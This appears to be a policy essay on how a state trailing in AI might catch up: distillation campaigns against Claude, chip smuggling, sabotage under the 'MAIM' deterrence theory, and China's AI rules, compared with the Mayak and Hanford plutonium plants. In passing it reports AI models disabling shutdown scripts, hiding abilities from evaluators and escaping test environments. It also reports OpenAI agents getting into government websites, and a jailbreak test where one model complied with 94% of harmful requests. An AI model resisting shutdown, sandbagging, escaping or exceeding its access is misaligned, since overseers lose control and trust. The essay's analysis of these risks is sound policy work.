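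A trailing state that stole secrets like the ones Ding took could catch up while cutting fewer corners. Plans for a supercomputer save years of engineering, but a developer that has them must still train and test its own models. Stolen weights would give a state a finished system at once, along with whatever dangers the original developer had been managing.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

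Distillation doesn't require an insider. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, but Anthropic objected that these companies had copied a competitor's model in breach of its terms. OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

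On September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six companies of distilling American models, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had already named. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as saying that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced commercial model.

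Beijing gave two rather different answers the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own "technological self-reliance and strength" (Associated Press, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry also called the allegations groundless, but it defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

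The charge of a double standard has some merit, since authors, artists and publishers are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making the accusation. But the claim that Chinese developers distill heavily doesn't rest only on American sources. Anthropic's May paper cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called distillation a "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who said distillation let them avoid building their own data.

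It is harder to say how much the copying helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, but a model can learn a lot from a small number of good examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples when it passed on the abilities of its R1 model to several smaller ones in January 2025.

CyberScoop reports that, according to the advisory, Beijing tacitly encourages distillation without directing it, and the Associated Press quotes the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness". If this is right, Chinese companies carry out distillation and the party-state tolerates it, so the practice is weak evidence of how much risk the leadership itself would accept.

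### Whether copying replaces cutting corners

Copying could make a trailing state calmer because it is cheap. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) describes distillation as a low-cost way to improve weaker models and doubts that Washington's plans to stop it will frighten Chinese laboratories. This supports the case for fast following, since each new American release gives a patient state more to copy.

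But a follower can't win by copying, as Gan's model suggested. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Copying therefore reassures a trailing state's leaders only if they can accept second place.

In the worked example from the race models, suppose, again for illustration, that copying raises a close follower's chance of winning safely from 20% to 30%. The result then depends on how much copying helps a follower that also cuts corners. (As before, *W* is the value of winning, and a disaster counts as a loss of 1.)

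| Close follower | Chance of winning if safe | Chance of winning if risky | Gambles if *W* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 20% | 40% | 0.625 |
| Copying helps equally either way | 30% | 50% | about 0.67 |
| Copying mostly helps if safe | 30% | 42% | about 1.28 |

If copying adds 10 points whether or not the follower skips tests, the threshold hardly changes, because skipping tests is still worth 20 points. The follower becomes much more cautious only if copying provides the gain it would otherwise get from skipping tests. For a state that starts far behind, copying could make matters worse by turning it into a close follower, which lowers its threshold from 4 to 0.625.

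A detail in Anthropic's report suggests that companies that copy also hurry. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This shows how fast MiniMax collects data, but not how it tests its models. Still, a company that copies each American release is racing competitors that do the same, so it can gain a month by skipping a month of testing.

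### Smuggled and rented chips

Extra compute is a better substitute for cutting corners than distillation is, because it directly relieves the shortage of chips. Testing also uses compute, so having more chips makes it easier for a developer to be careful, though it could instead use them all on a larger model.

Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

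Chris McGuire, who worked on technology controls in the Biden White House, said in 2026 that DeepSeek could legally have trained its V4 model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud services (Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*). Rhodium Group reports that when the Commerce Department restricted compute rentals in November, it also blacklisted seven Southeast Asian entities, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

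Renting chips has one safety advantage over smuggling them. McGuire mentioned the argument that it is better to have Chinese developers on American clouds, because an American company could cut them off if their work became alarming. The host, Sebastian Mallaby, doubted that a cloud company could do this without knowing which customers were Chinese. The objection is fair, but nobody outside China can switch off a smuggled chip in a Chinese data center. A crackdown that stopped renting but not smuggling would give up what little outside control there is.

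Anthropic argues that distillation itself needs a good deal of compute, so tighter chip controls would also limit copying. If so, controls that worked would take away both buying advanced chips and distillation, which are two of the safer ways to catch up.

### Copies without their safeguards

The main argument against relying on copying is that a copied model may keep the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its February report that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, went further in an April memo, saying that distillation lets foreign developers deliberately strip out security protocols, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*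 (2026).

A copied model will probably lose some of the original's safeguards. Anthropic says all three campaigns targeted particular skills, especially coding, reasoning and using software tools. Someone collecting examples of good code has no use for examples of Claude refusing to help with a pathogen. Like a thief who steals the weights, a copier also doesn't get the protections outside the model, such as programs that screen conversations, or what the developer learned in testing.

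But Anthropic reports no test of the claim. People tend to cite a CAISI test that used a well-known trick for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 went along with 94% of the plainly harmful requests, while the American models tested for comparison went along with 8%. That compares DeepSeek with American companies, rather than a copy with its source. DeepSeek might have done less safety training, in which case its model would have complied just as often without distillation.

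A direct test would distill a model with strong safeguards into a weaker one, then compare how often each refuses dangerous requests. It would also need a third model, similar to the copy but trained on other data, to separate the effect of distillation from the effect of a careless developer. In the nearest experiment, a smaller one from 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues took chatbots that already had safeguards and trained them further on harmless questions and answers, including a set that an OpenAI model had written. The chatbots became more willing to help with harmful requests, although nothing in the new data encouraged it. Training on another model's ordinary output can therefore weaken safeguards by accident. A developer that checks for this can repair much of the damage with more training.

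Chinese developers add restraints when they have to. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write answers to questions about dissidents and Party leaders that censors would accept, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. DeepSeek was evidently willing to put effort into the safeguards its government demands, and it could have put the same effort into getting its models to refuse requests about weapons.

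This suggests that copying affects where a developer can cut corners more than whether it can. The follower saves time building the model and then has to decide whether to use some of it for testing and safeguards before release. A careless follower will reach dangerous abilities sooner by copying them than by having to discover them.

Just Security, a site on national security law, argues that the US should act because copied abilities could reach China's military and intelligence services. A military that wanted a model for attacking networks would regard its refusals as a fault and soon remove them, even if they had been copied perfectly.

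### Holding the leader back

A state that can't catch up might try to slow the leader down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility. The theory is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

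Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state seems about to build AI that would let it dominate all the others, its rivals would sabotage the project out of fear. They would begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as physical attacks on data centers. Since data centers are large, fragile and hard to hide, each state should expect an open bid for dominance to fail, and so should not make one. They think the great powers are already more or less in this position. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they want to keep it stable by having states say clearly what would provoke an attack, let rivals see something of what their data centers are doing, and build them away from cities.

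A trailing state that can stop the leader doesn't need to outrun it, so it could use sabotage instead of cutting corners. Unlike a reckless release, sabotage doesn't require the state to be close behind. The race models omit this option. A state with poor AI and good hackers might have a 5% chance of winning by cutting corners and a much better chance of delaying the leader by a year.

MAIM could also discourage recklessness. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a state that loses control of its AI while rushing "jeopardizes the security of all states", so rivals would have a reason to sabotage a careless project even if that project were behind. A trailing state that knew this might take more care, or might equally well take the same risks in secret.

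Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticizes the theory, arguing that states can't see each other's progress well enough. They can count data centers, but an important advance may be an idea known only to a few researchers, so a government could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected that once AI systems were improving themselves, events might move too fast for a rival to notice and respond. States would then need much earlier warning lines, which would be harder to agree on.

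Other critics reject the nuclear comparison. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would attack first, based on a guess about what its rival will be able to do. The rival may not accept the bombing of a data center as a limited measure, and a war between two nuclear powers could follow. The economist Sebastien Laye, who wrote the Washington Examiner article, finds the theory useful to think with but considers the Cold War analogy outdated and speculative.

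Sabotage may also achieve too little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the US and Israel are widely believed to have built, wrecked around a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges by 2010, but a few years later Iran was enriching more uranium than before. A developer with backup copies of its models in several places could probably resume training within months. A leader that expected sabotage would also have reason to hide its work and rush to finish it, which is the opposite of what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want.

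China has some of the means to sabotage American AI. In February 2024, US agencies warned that hackers working for the Chinese state had gained access to American energy, water and communications systems, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. Data centers need all three. This is evidence that China is preparing for a conflict, most likely over Taiwan, not that it plans to stop American AI. Such a plan would make sense only if Chinese leaders believed that an American victory in AI was close and would be permanent, and most of their public statements suggest that they don't.

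### Which way the omission biases the inference

The records of Meta, xAI and Google can't show how theft, copying or sabotage would turn out. An American company that was behind could hurry, spend more or hire people away from its rivals. It could not attack OpenAI's data centers, and it had no government willing to overlook large-scale copying from foreigners. The evidence from companies therefore comes from organizations that had few ways to catch up, one of which was haste.

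The behavior of trailing companies is probably an exaggerated guide to how readily a trailing state would skip tests. A state whose companies can distill American models and run them on smuggled or rented chips has other ways to keep up, and several of them help more than saving a month of testing. But the same evidence understates how dangerous a trailing state could be overall, because no company has put a stolen system in military hands or attacked a rival's laboratory.

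If the US used export controls to stop distillation, chip smuggling and the rental of chips abroad, Chinese developers would have choices closer to those xAI had, and trailing American companies would be a better guide to their behavior. The Chinese government could still use its hackers and would have more reason to, so its behavior would be harder to predict from that of American companies.

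## Who directs and who restrains a state's AI laboratories

If tighter export controls left Chinese developers with fewer ways to catch up, how many corners they cut would depend partly on whether anyone in China stopped them. An American AI company answers to customers who can leave, investors who can sell, courts that can award damages and, in California, a state regulator. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines how California is carrying out its 2025 frontier AI law. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

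Chinese developers also answer to customers, investors and courts, but the officials who can stop a release belong to the same party-state that wants the country to catch up. A government in that position could restrain its developers more firmly than any outside regulator could, or it could be lenient because it needs them.

### Whom Chinese developers answer to

Lee sorts the Chinese bureaucracy into two loose camps. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration put the Party's control first. The National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology want speed, and they carry out much of the AI+ program. Local officials mostly favor speed too, since they have their own reasons to build data centers and show that people are using AI.

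The camps overlap. The industry ministry helped issue the rules on labeling AI content, and the Cyberspace Administration supervises the committee that writes China's AI safety framework.

People who worry mainly about AI escaping human control have much less power than either camp. The Ministry of Science and Technology helped issue trial rules for ethics reviews, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has drawn up warning lines for dangerous capabilities. China's counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of research institutions that can't regulate anyone. Lee also points out that Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so an official who calls for more *anquan* may want developers to test their models more thoroughly or to censor them more strictly.

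The state also owns shares in some of the companies. In 2021 a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board. Stakes like this are too small to matter financially, and officials have used them mainly to oversee content.

According to Lee, Chinese developers usually worry most about regulatory violations, especially those involving politically sensitive content, because a violation could put future business at risk. A company with a small safety team will probably assign it to the risks that could soon shut the company down. Developers do test for other dangers, but nobody requires them to publish the results.

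Chinese officials act quickly on instructions from the top. In a July 8 speech to scientists, Xi Jinping called AI an increasingly obvious double-edged sword, and Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) noted that his tone had shifted from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". On July 17 he told the World AI Conference that AI must always remain under human control, and called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). The safety framework released two months later repeats that list word for word. If Xi wanted every powerful model tested for dangerous abilities before release, officials would probably act just as quickly. They would also act quickly if he told them to speed up AI development, and in the same speech he said AI should advance both quickly and steadily.

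The civilian rules on public AI services don't apply to the armed forces. The military made "intelligentization", roughly the use of AI throughout warfare, a formal goal in a 2019 white paper. Lee found little support for restraint in published doctrine, but that doctrine is a poor guide to private doubts. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defense experts worried about the data, sensors and networks that military AI depends on, and whether commanders could trust it. Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi, who met in November 2026, had agreed to keep people involved when armies use AI to make decisions, but Beijing's brief account of the talks adds little, according to jacquesthibs.

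### What the Minister of State Security wants

Chen Yixin's September 2026 essay is the fullest public account of how China's security services think about AI. In Cowhig's partial translation, *2026* (2026), Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement", then lists six groups of risks.

1. Hostile forces use AI to spread political rumors and stir up conflict.
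2. AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and attack critical infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data by putting it into foreign AI products.
4. Some countries restrict access to advanced technology in the name of national security.
5. AI is developing faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it.
6. AI is changing how countries fight wars.

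On cyberattacks, Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade". Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, noted that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China and didn't discuss China's own hacking. Chen came closest to discussing the dangers of autonomous AI in a remark about open-source agents nicknamed "lobsters", which became popular in China in early 2026. In the essay, as quoted in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长* (2026), Chen wrote that outsiders could take remote control of a user's device through these agents, which is a danger from intruders rather than from the agents themselves.

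Chen's requests are fairly modest. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, and specific laws on AI research, development, use and oversight. The platform and the laws could help restrain a reckless laboratory, depending on what officials chose to look for. Chen also wants more research on chips and basic software.

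That last request bears on whether companies' behavior predicts a state's, because Chen, as security minister, counts China's dependence on foreign technology as a security risk in its own right, and building up domestic technology is part of the remedy. The safety framework also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks to AI supply chains. If falling further behind counts as a danger, a wider gap could lead the security services, which one would expect to argue for caution, to press for speed along with the planners. But they could press for more chips without pressing for less testing, and Chen didn't ask for less testing.

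Beijing has no interest in slowing AI development at Americans' suggestion. Lee reports that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". The headline of Rao (2026), *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, includes both the rejection and Chen's warnings.

### The rules at the end of 2026

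The most important rules, which date from August 2023, apply to companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. These companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. A 2024 standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sets out what the assessment should cover. It lists 31 risks, the first of which is content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The developer must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The developer must also write at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so it can't pass by refusing every political question.

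This mostly tests what a model says, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The 2023 rules also exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a laboratory could use a powerful model internally, for example to design its successor, without registering it. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and the rules would not apply to that work until the company offered the result to the public.

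Rules in force since September 2025 require AI-generated content to carry visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. The labels help people recognize fakes and officials trace them.

China's Cybersecurity Law has had a clause on AI since January 2026. According to *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (Zou, 2026), the clause commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power and to improving risk monitoring and safety supervision. The revised law also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for network operators whose neglect of their security duties does especially serious damage. Z.ai spent more than that on research in an average day in the first half of 2026. The individuals responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan, which might be a stronger deterrent.

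In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published an opinion guiding courts on disputes over AI. Its examples include faked faces and voices and generated text that damages someone's reputation. In most cases the victim has to show that the provider was at fault. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, adds that under the court's official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. That could eventually give a company a reason to test its agents thoroughly.

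TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives the fullest treatment of the danger of losing control. The committee says AI is already tending to speed up its own development, as models improve themselves, and warns that it may advance beyond what people can predict and control. It cites reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of test environments into real systems. It also acknowledges that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy.

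The framework added preventing loss of control to its principles only in the 2025 edition. In China Daily, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory called this change a "major leap". Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the 2025 edition still focused firmly on the content of information, alongside its newer concerns. Under the 2026 edition, innovation is the first priority and regulators are to leave room for mistakes.

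The framework is guidance, not law, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark. Other Chinese standards, such as the 2024 standard for security assessments, started out as advice and became hard to ignore once regulators relied on them. The framework may therefore matter more in a few years than it does now.

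The newest proposal would control exports. In October 2026 the commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

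The ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims. In principle, licensing could let Beijing stop a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, a power that no other Chinese rule clearly provides. But the draft would regulate where technology goes, and a company could comply without running any safety tests.

| Rule | Status | What it mainly restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and registration | Binding since August 2023 | Political and other forbidden speech |
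| Labeling | Binding since September 2025 | Fakes and anonymous AI content |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | Binding since January 2026 | Careless network security |
| Supreme People's Court opinion | Guides courts since September 2026 | Harm to particular people |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Voluntary, September 2026 | Loss of control, misuse and other risks |
| Export controls | Draft of October 2026, with registration in the meantime | Transfer of technology abroad |

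China's rules that address dangerous capabilities most directly are voluntary or unfinished, and its strictest binding rules are about speech. Even so, China already requires public AI services to pass a government review before release, which US federal law does not. Adding tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks to that review would be much easier than creating a review from nothing. However, the officials who run it may be too busy to do much more. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, and probably few officials have the skill to examine the most capable ones in depth.

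### Releases that the state delayed or stopped

The clearest delay came in 2023, when Chinese developers were rushing to release rivals to ChatGPT. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March but opened it to the general public only on August 31, after the Cyberspace Administration had approved it and several competitors. A small company had tried to move faster that February, but its chatbot, ChatYuan, went offline within days, after users posted answers that called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression and described China's economy in gloomy terms. A notice to users cited suspected violations of the law.

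China held its own companies back for months while it was plainly behind. This is evidence against the simplest version of the inference, in which being behind makes a government approve everything. The delay probably hurt Baidu more by losing it customers than by slowing its research, since it could keep training models while it waited.

China's position behind the United States may have softened its AI rules. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft in April 2023 that covered research as well as public services and required AI output to be true and accurate. The final version came out in July, with the National Development and Reform Commission, the industry ministry and four other agencies as co-authors. It exempted research and required companies only to take effective steps to make their output more accurate. Companies and scholars had complained that the draft would cripple Chinese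 AI, and the government was worried about a weak economy. These pressures coincided, so it's hard to say how much of the change was due to the American lead. The State Council, China's cabinet, also included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025.

Later delays had more to do with trade and industry. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration was holding up Apple's plan to offer AI features in China with Alibaba, as tension over American tariffs grew. Two months later the newspaper reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips, which kept failing.

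None of these delays was a response to the risk that someone might misuse a model or that it might act outside human control. The capability lag may be one reason, since Chinese regulators had few domestic models dangerous enough to block until 2026.

### Whether governments police what they own or favor

Other industries offer better evidence about how strictly governments regulate government-run organizations. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared American power plants, hospitals and water utilities run by cities and counties with privately owned ones subject to the same environmental laws. The study covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

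Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break the Clean Air Act, and 20% more likely to commit a violation regulators rank as high priority. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations and were 29% more likely to violate monitoring rules, for example by failing to test their water. That failure is fairly similar to an AI developer skipping its safety tests.

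Regulators were also more lenient with public facilities. Among power plants and hospitals that broke the law, public ones were 20% less likely to be fined, though only 1% less likely to receive any punishment. Public water utilities were about 3% less likely to face formal enforcement.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute this mostly to incentives. Taxpayers or ratepayers pay a city's fine, a regulator can't easily close a town's only waterworks, and a mayor has political ways to fight a penalty that a business doesn't. A Chinese ministry would have similar trouble punishing a state laboratory. But most of the differences between public and private facilities are modest, and some may reflect things other than ownership, such as tight public budgets, because the study compares different facilities. It also doesn't examine whether a government becomes more lenient when it is behind in a competition.

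Most leading Chinese AI developers are private companies that the state favors, so *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), by Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang, is closer to their situation. It looked at worker deaths at listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as mining and construction. Fisman and Wang counted a company as politically connected if one of its top executives had held a senior government post.

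Connected companies had two to three times the death rate of unconnected ones. Fisman and Wang also found this pattern when they compared the same company in years with and without a connected executive. This makes it less likely that well-connected people just happened to work for dangerous companies, although a company might hire a former official just as it takes on riskier work.

Connections apparently did harm by letting companies avoid expensive safety precautions. Safety inspections led to fewer reports of major violations at connected companies than at others in years without a fatal accident, but just as many in years with one. Connections don't seem to have protected companies after a fatal accident, since their share prices also fell and the well-connected executives tended to leave.

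A favored AI developer might likewise get a lenient review before release but no leniency after a disaster. The threat of later punishment evidently didn't make the connected companies safe, and a disaster large enough to bring down a leading AI developer could do far more harm than a mine collapse.

Fisman and Wang also found that connections had a weaker effect in provinces where local officials' promotions depended on meeting safety targets. Chinese officials can therefore police favored companies when their own careers depend on it. This is consistent with official figures, in which coal mining deaths fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to fewer than 300 in 2020 while production more than doubled. Some of that improvement may not be real. In a later study, Fisman and Wang looked at a program that limited accidental deaths in each province and found that reported deaths clustered just below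 the limit, which suggests that officials had adjusted the numbers.

The AI targets that local officials face are for adoption. A safety target would also be harder to write for AI than it was for coal. Mine deaths are easy to define, even if officials sometimes hide them, but there is no agreed way to count the times an AI system nearly got out of control.

Beijing's favor doesn't always last, either. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi started trading in New York, the Cyberspace Administration opened an investigation into the company's handling of data, and it soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later it fined Didi 8 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion. Didi was one of China's most successful technology companies, and the case scared investors away from others like it. The leadership accepted that loss of investment to control data. It would presumably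 accept a similar loss to stop an AI model, but only if it believed the model could threaten the Party.

### The American government as promoter and regulator

The leading state had the same conflict of interest in 2026. Lee reports that Donald Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. The Commerce Department ran a program to promote American AI exports. But new models had made officials nervous, especially about cyberattacks. In *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, Bhutia describes how governments that had preferred to leave the industry alone began to change their minds, and includes Trump's order on screening models before release in that change.

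The June order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. It explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

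The government moved the other way on September 29, when Trump and AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment to internal safety controls at a White House lunch. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Days before the lunch, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had gotten into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

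The American and Chinese governments therefore both promote their AI companies and decide when to stop them, so this conflict of interest isn't limited to the trailing side. The American government had strong commercial reasons to leave Anthropic's models on the market but withdrew them anyway. It acted without published criteria, through a law meant for exports, and three months later it endorsed self-regulation. China's rules for public releases are older and more predictable, though they are mostly aimed at speech.

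The larger difference between the United States and China is outside the executive branch. An American company can sue the government over an order it thinks unlawful, a state such as California can pass its own law, and reporters can publish what a company or an agency wants to hide. A Chinese developer has almost no way to resist an order to stop, which could make restraint more effective there, but its engineers also have almost no one to appeal to if officials order the laboratory to hurry.

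Most estimates of the capability lag imply that a Chinese developer will have a model as capable as the two that Anthropic withdrew by about the spring of 2027. The Chinese government will then have to decide for the first time whether to let a Chinese company release such a model, quite possibly with open weights. The existing security assessment mainly tests whether a model can avoid discussing politics.

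## What trailing states did in earlier technology races

Governments have made similar decisions about nuclear weapons, rockets and biological weapons, sometimes while they were behind. Those cases are more relevant to how a trailing state would act than the records of American AI companies, because states made the decisions.

An accident in a trailing state is by itself weak evidence that being behind caused it, since plutonium and rocket fuel are dangerous in any country. The evidence is stronger if the leading state did less harm with the same technology at a similar stage.

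### Plutonium at Mayak and Hanford

The US made the plutonium for its first bombs at Hanford, in eastern Washington State, where the first large reactor started up in September 1944. The Soviet Union started up its own first large reactor at Mayak, in the southern Urals, in June 1948 and tested a bomb in August 1949.

Theft helped the Soviet Union catch up with the United States in building an atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often estimate that this saved one or two years. To make the plutonium, the Soviet Union still needed reactors and a chemical plant to process their fuel, and even with the time saved, it ran them with little regard for safety.

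Between 1949 and 1956, Mayak released liquid waste into the Techa, a river with 41 villages and about 23,500 people downstream. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) puts the total at more than 100 petabecquerels (about 3 million curies) of radioactivity. About 98% of it entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951. Officials moved about 7,500 people away between 1953 and 1960, after they had received most of their dose. Average doses in the evacuated villages ranged from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts (mSv). People normally get 2 or 3 mSv a year from natural sources.

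In September 1957, the cooling failed on a tank of highly radioactive waste at the Mayak plant, and the tank exploded. The explosion, known as the Kyshtym accident, released about 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity. Around 90% of that fell close to the plant, and the wind spread the rest along a strip about 300 kilometers long. Officials evacuated about 10,200 people. In the three nearest villages, the average dose to bone marrow was 570 mSv.

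Mayak's workers received an average of 300 mSv in 1951, according to *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers*. International guidelines now allow an average of 20 mSv a year. Over their careers, the men averaged 540 mSv and the women 440 mSv. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* notes that Mayak workers received more on average than Japanese atomic bomb survivors, and substantially more than Hanford workers, whose career average was around 25 mSv.

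These figures are unusually good for a secret Soviet program. American and Russian scientists jointly studied about 30,000 workers and more than 60,000 local residents for some 30 years (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025, *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*). The US stopped paying for the work after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Hanford protected its workers much better than it protected people living nearby. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission*, nearly 1 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped from its stacks between 1944 and 1957, compared with 15 to 24 curies in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Most of Hanford's release came in 1945, when it was hurrying to supply the first bombs.

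The historian Kate Brown, who compares the two plants in her book *Plutopia*, thinks they polluted their surroundings about equally. Physics World gives the book's figure as at least 200 million curies each, while Brown said 350 million in an interview with the Carnegie Council, *Plutopia* (2017). The Techa releases and the Kyshtym explosion add up to only about 23 million, so most of Mayak's total probably went into the lakes and ponds where the plant put its waste. Equal totals could still have caused different amounts of harm, because a curie does less harm in a waste pond than in a river that villagers drink from.

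The Soviet plant was therefore worse than the American one, at least for its workers and the people living along the Techa. Brown gives three reasons. Managers saved money on training, buildings and radiation monitoring. Security officials kept workers ignorant of how dangerous the materials were. Operators were also rushing to make the first bomb cores and end the American monopoly, which is the only one of the three reasons related to being behind.

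The timing loosely fits that rush. According to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, average doses stayed at about 200 mSv a year or higher until 1953. They then fell, although the Soviet Union still had far fewer bombs than the US. Doses were highest while it was building its first few weapons and learning to run a new kind of plant. Ignorance can't fully explain the high doses, because Mayak monitored its workers' exposure from the start.

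The Soviets also had a fair idea of how Hanford handled its waste. In Northwest News Network's *Twin Atomic Cities* (2013), Brown says they wanted to keep up with the Americans and would cut corners on waste if the Americans did. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment similarly became more reckless after their opponents had acted recklessly.

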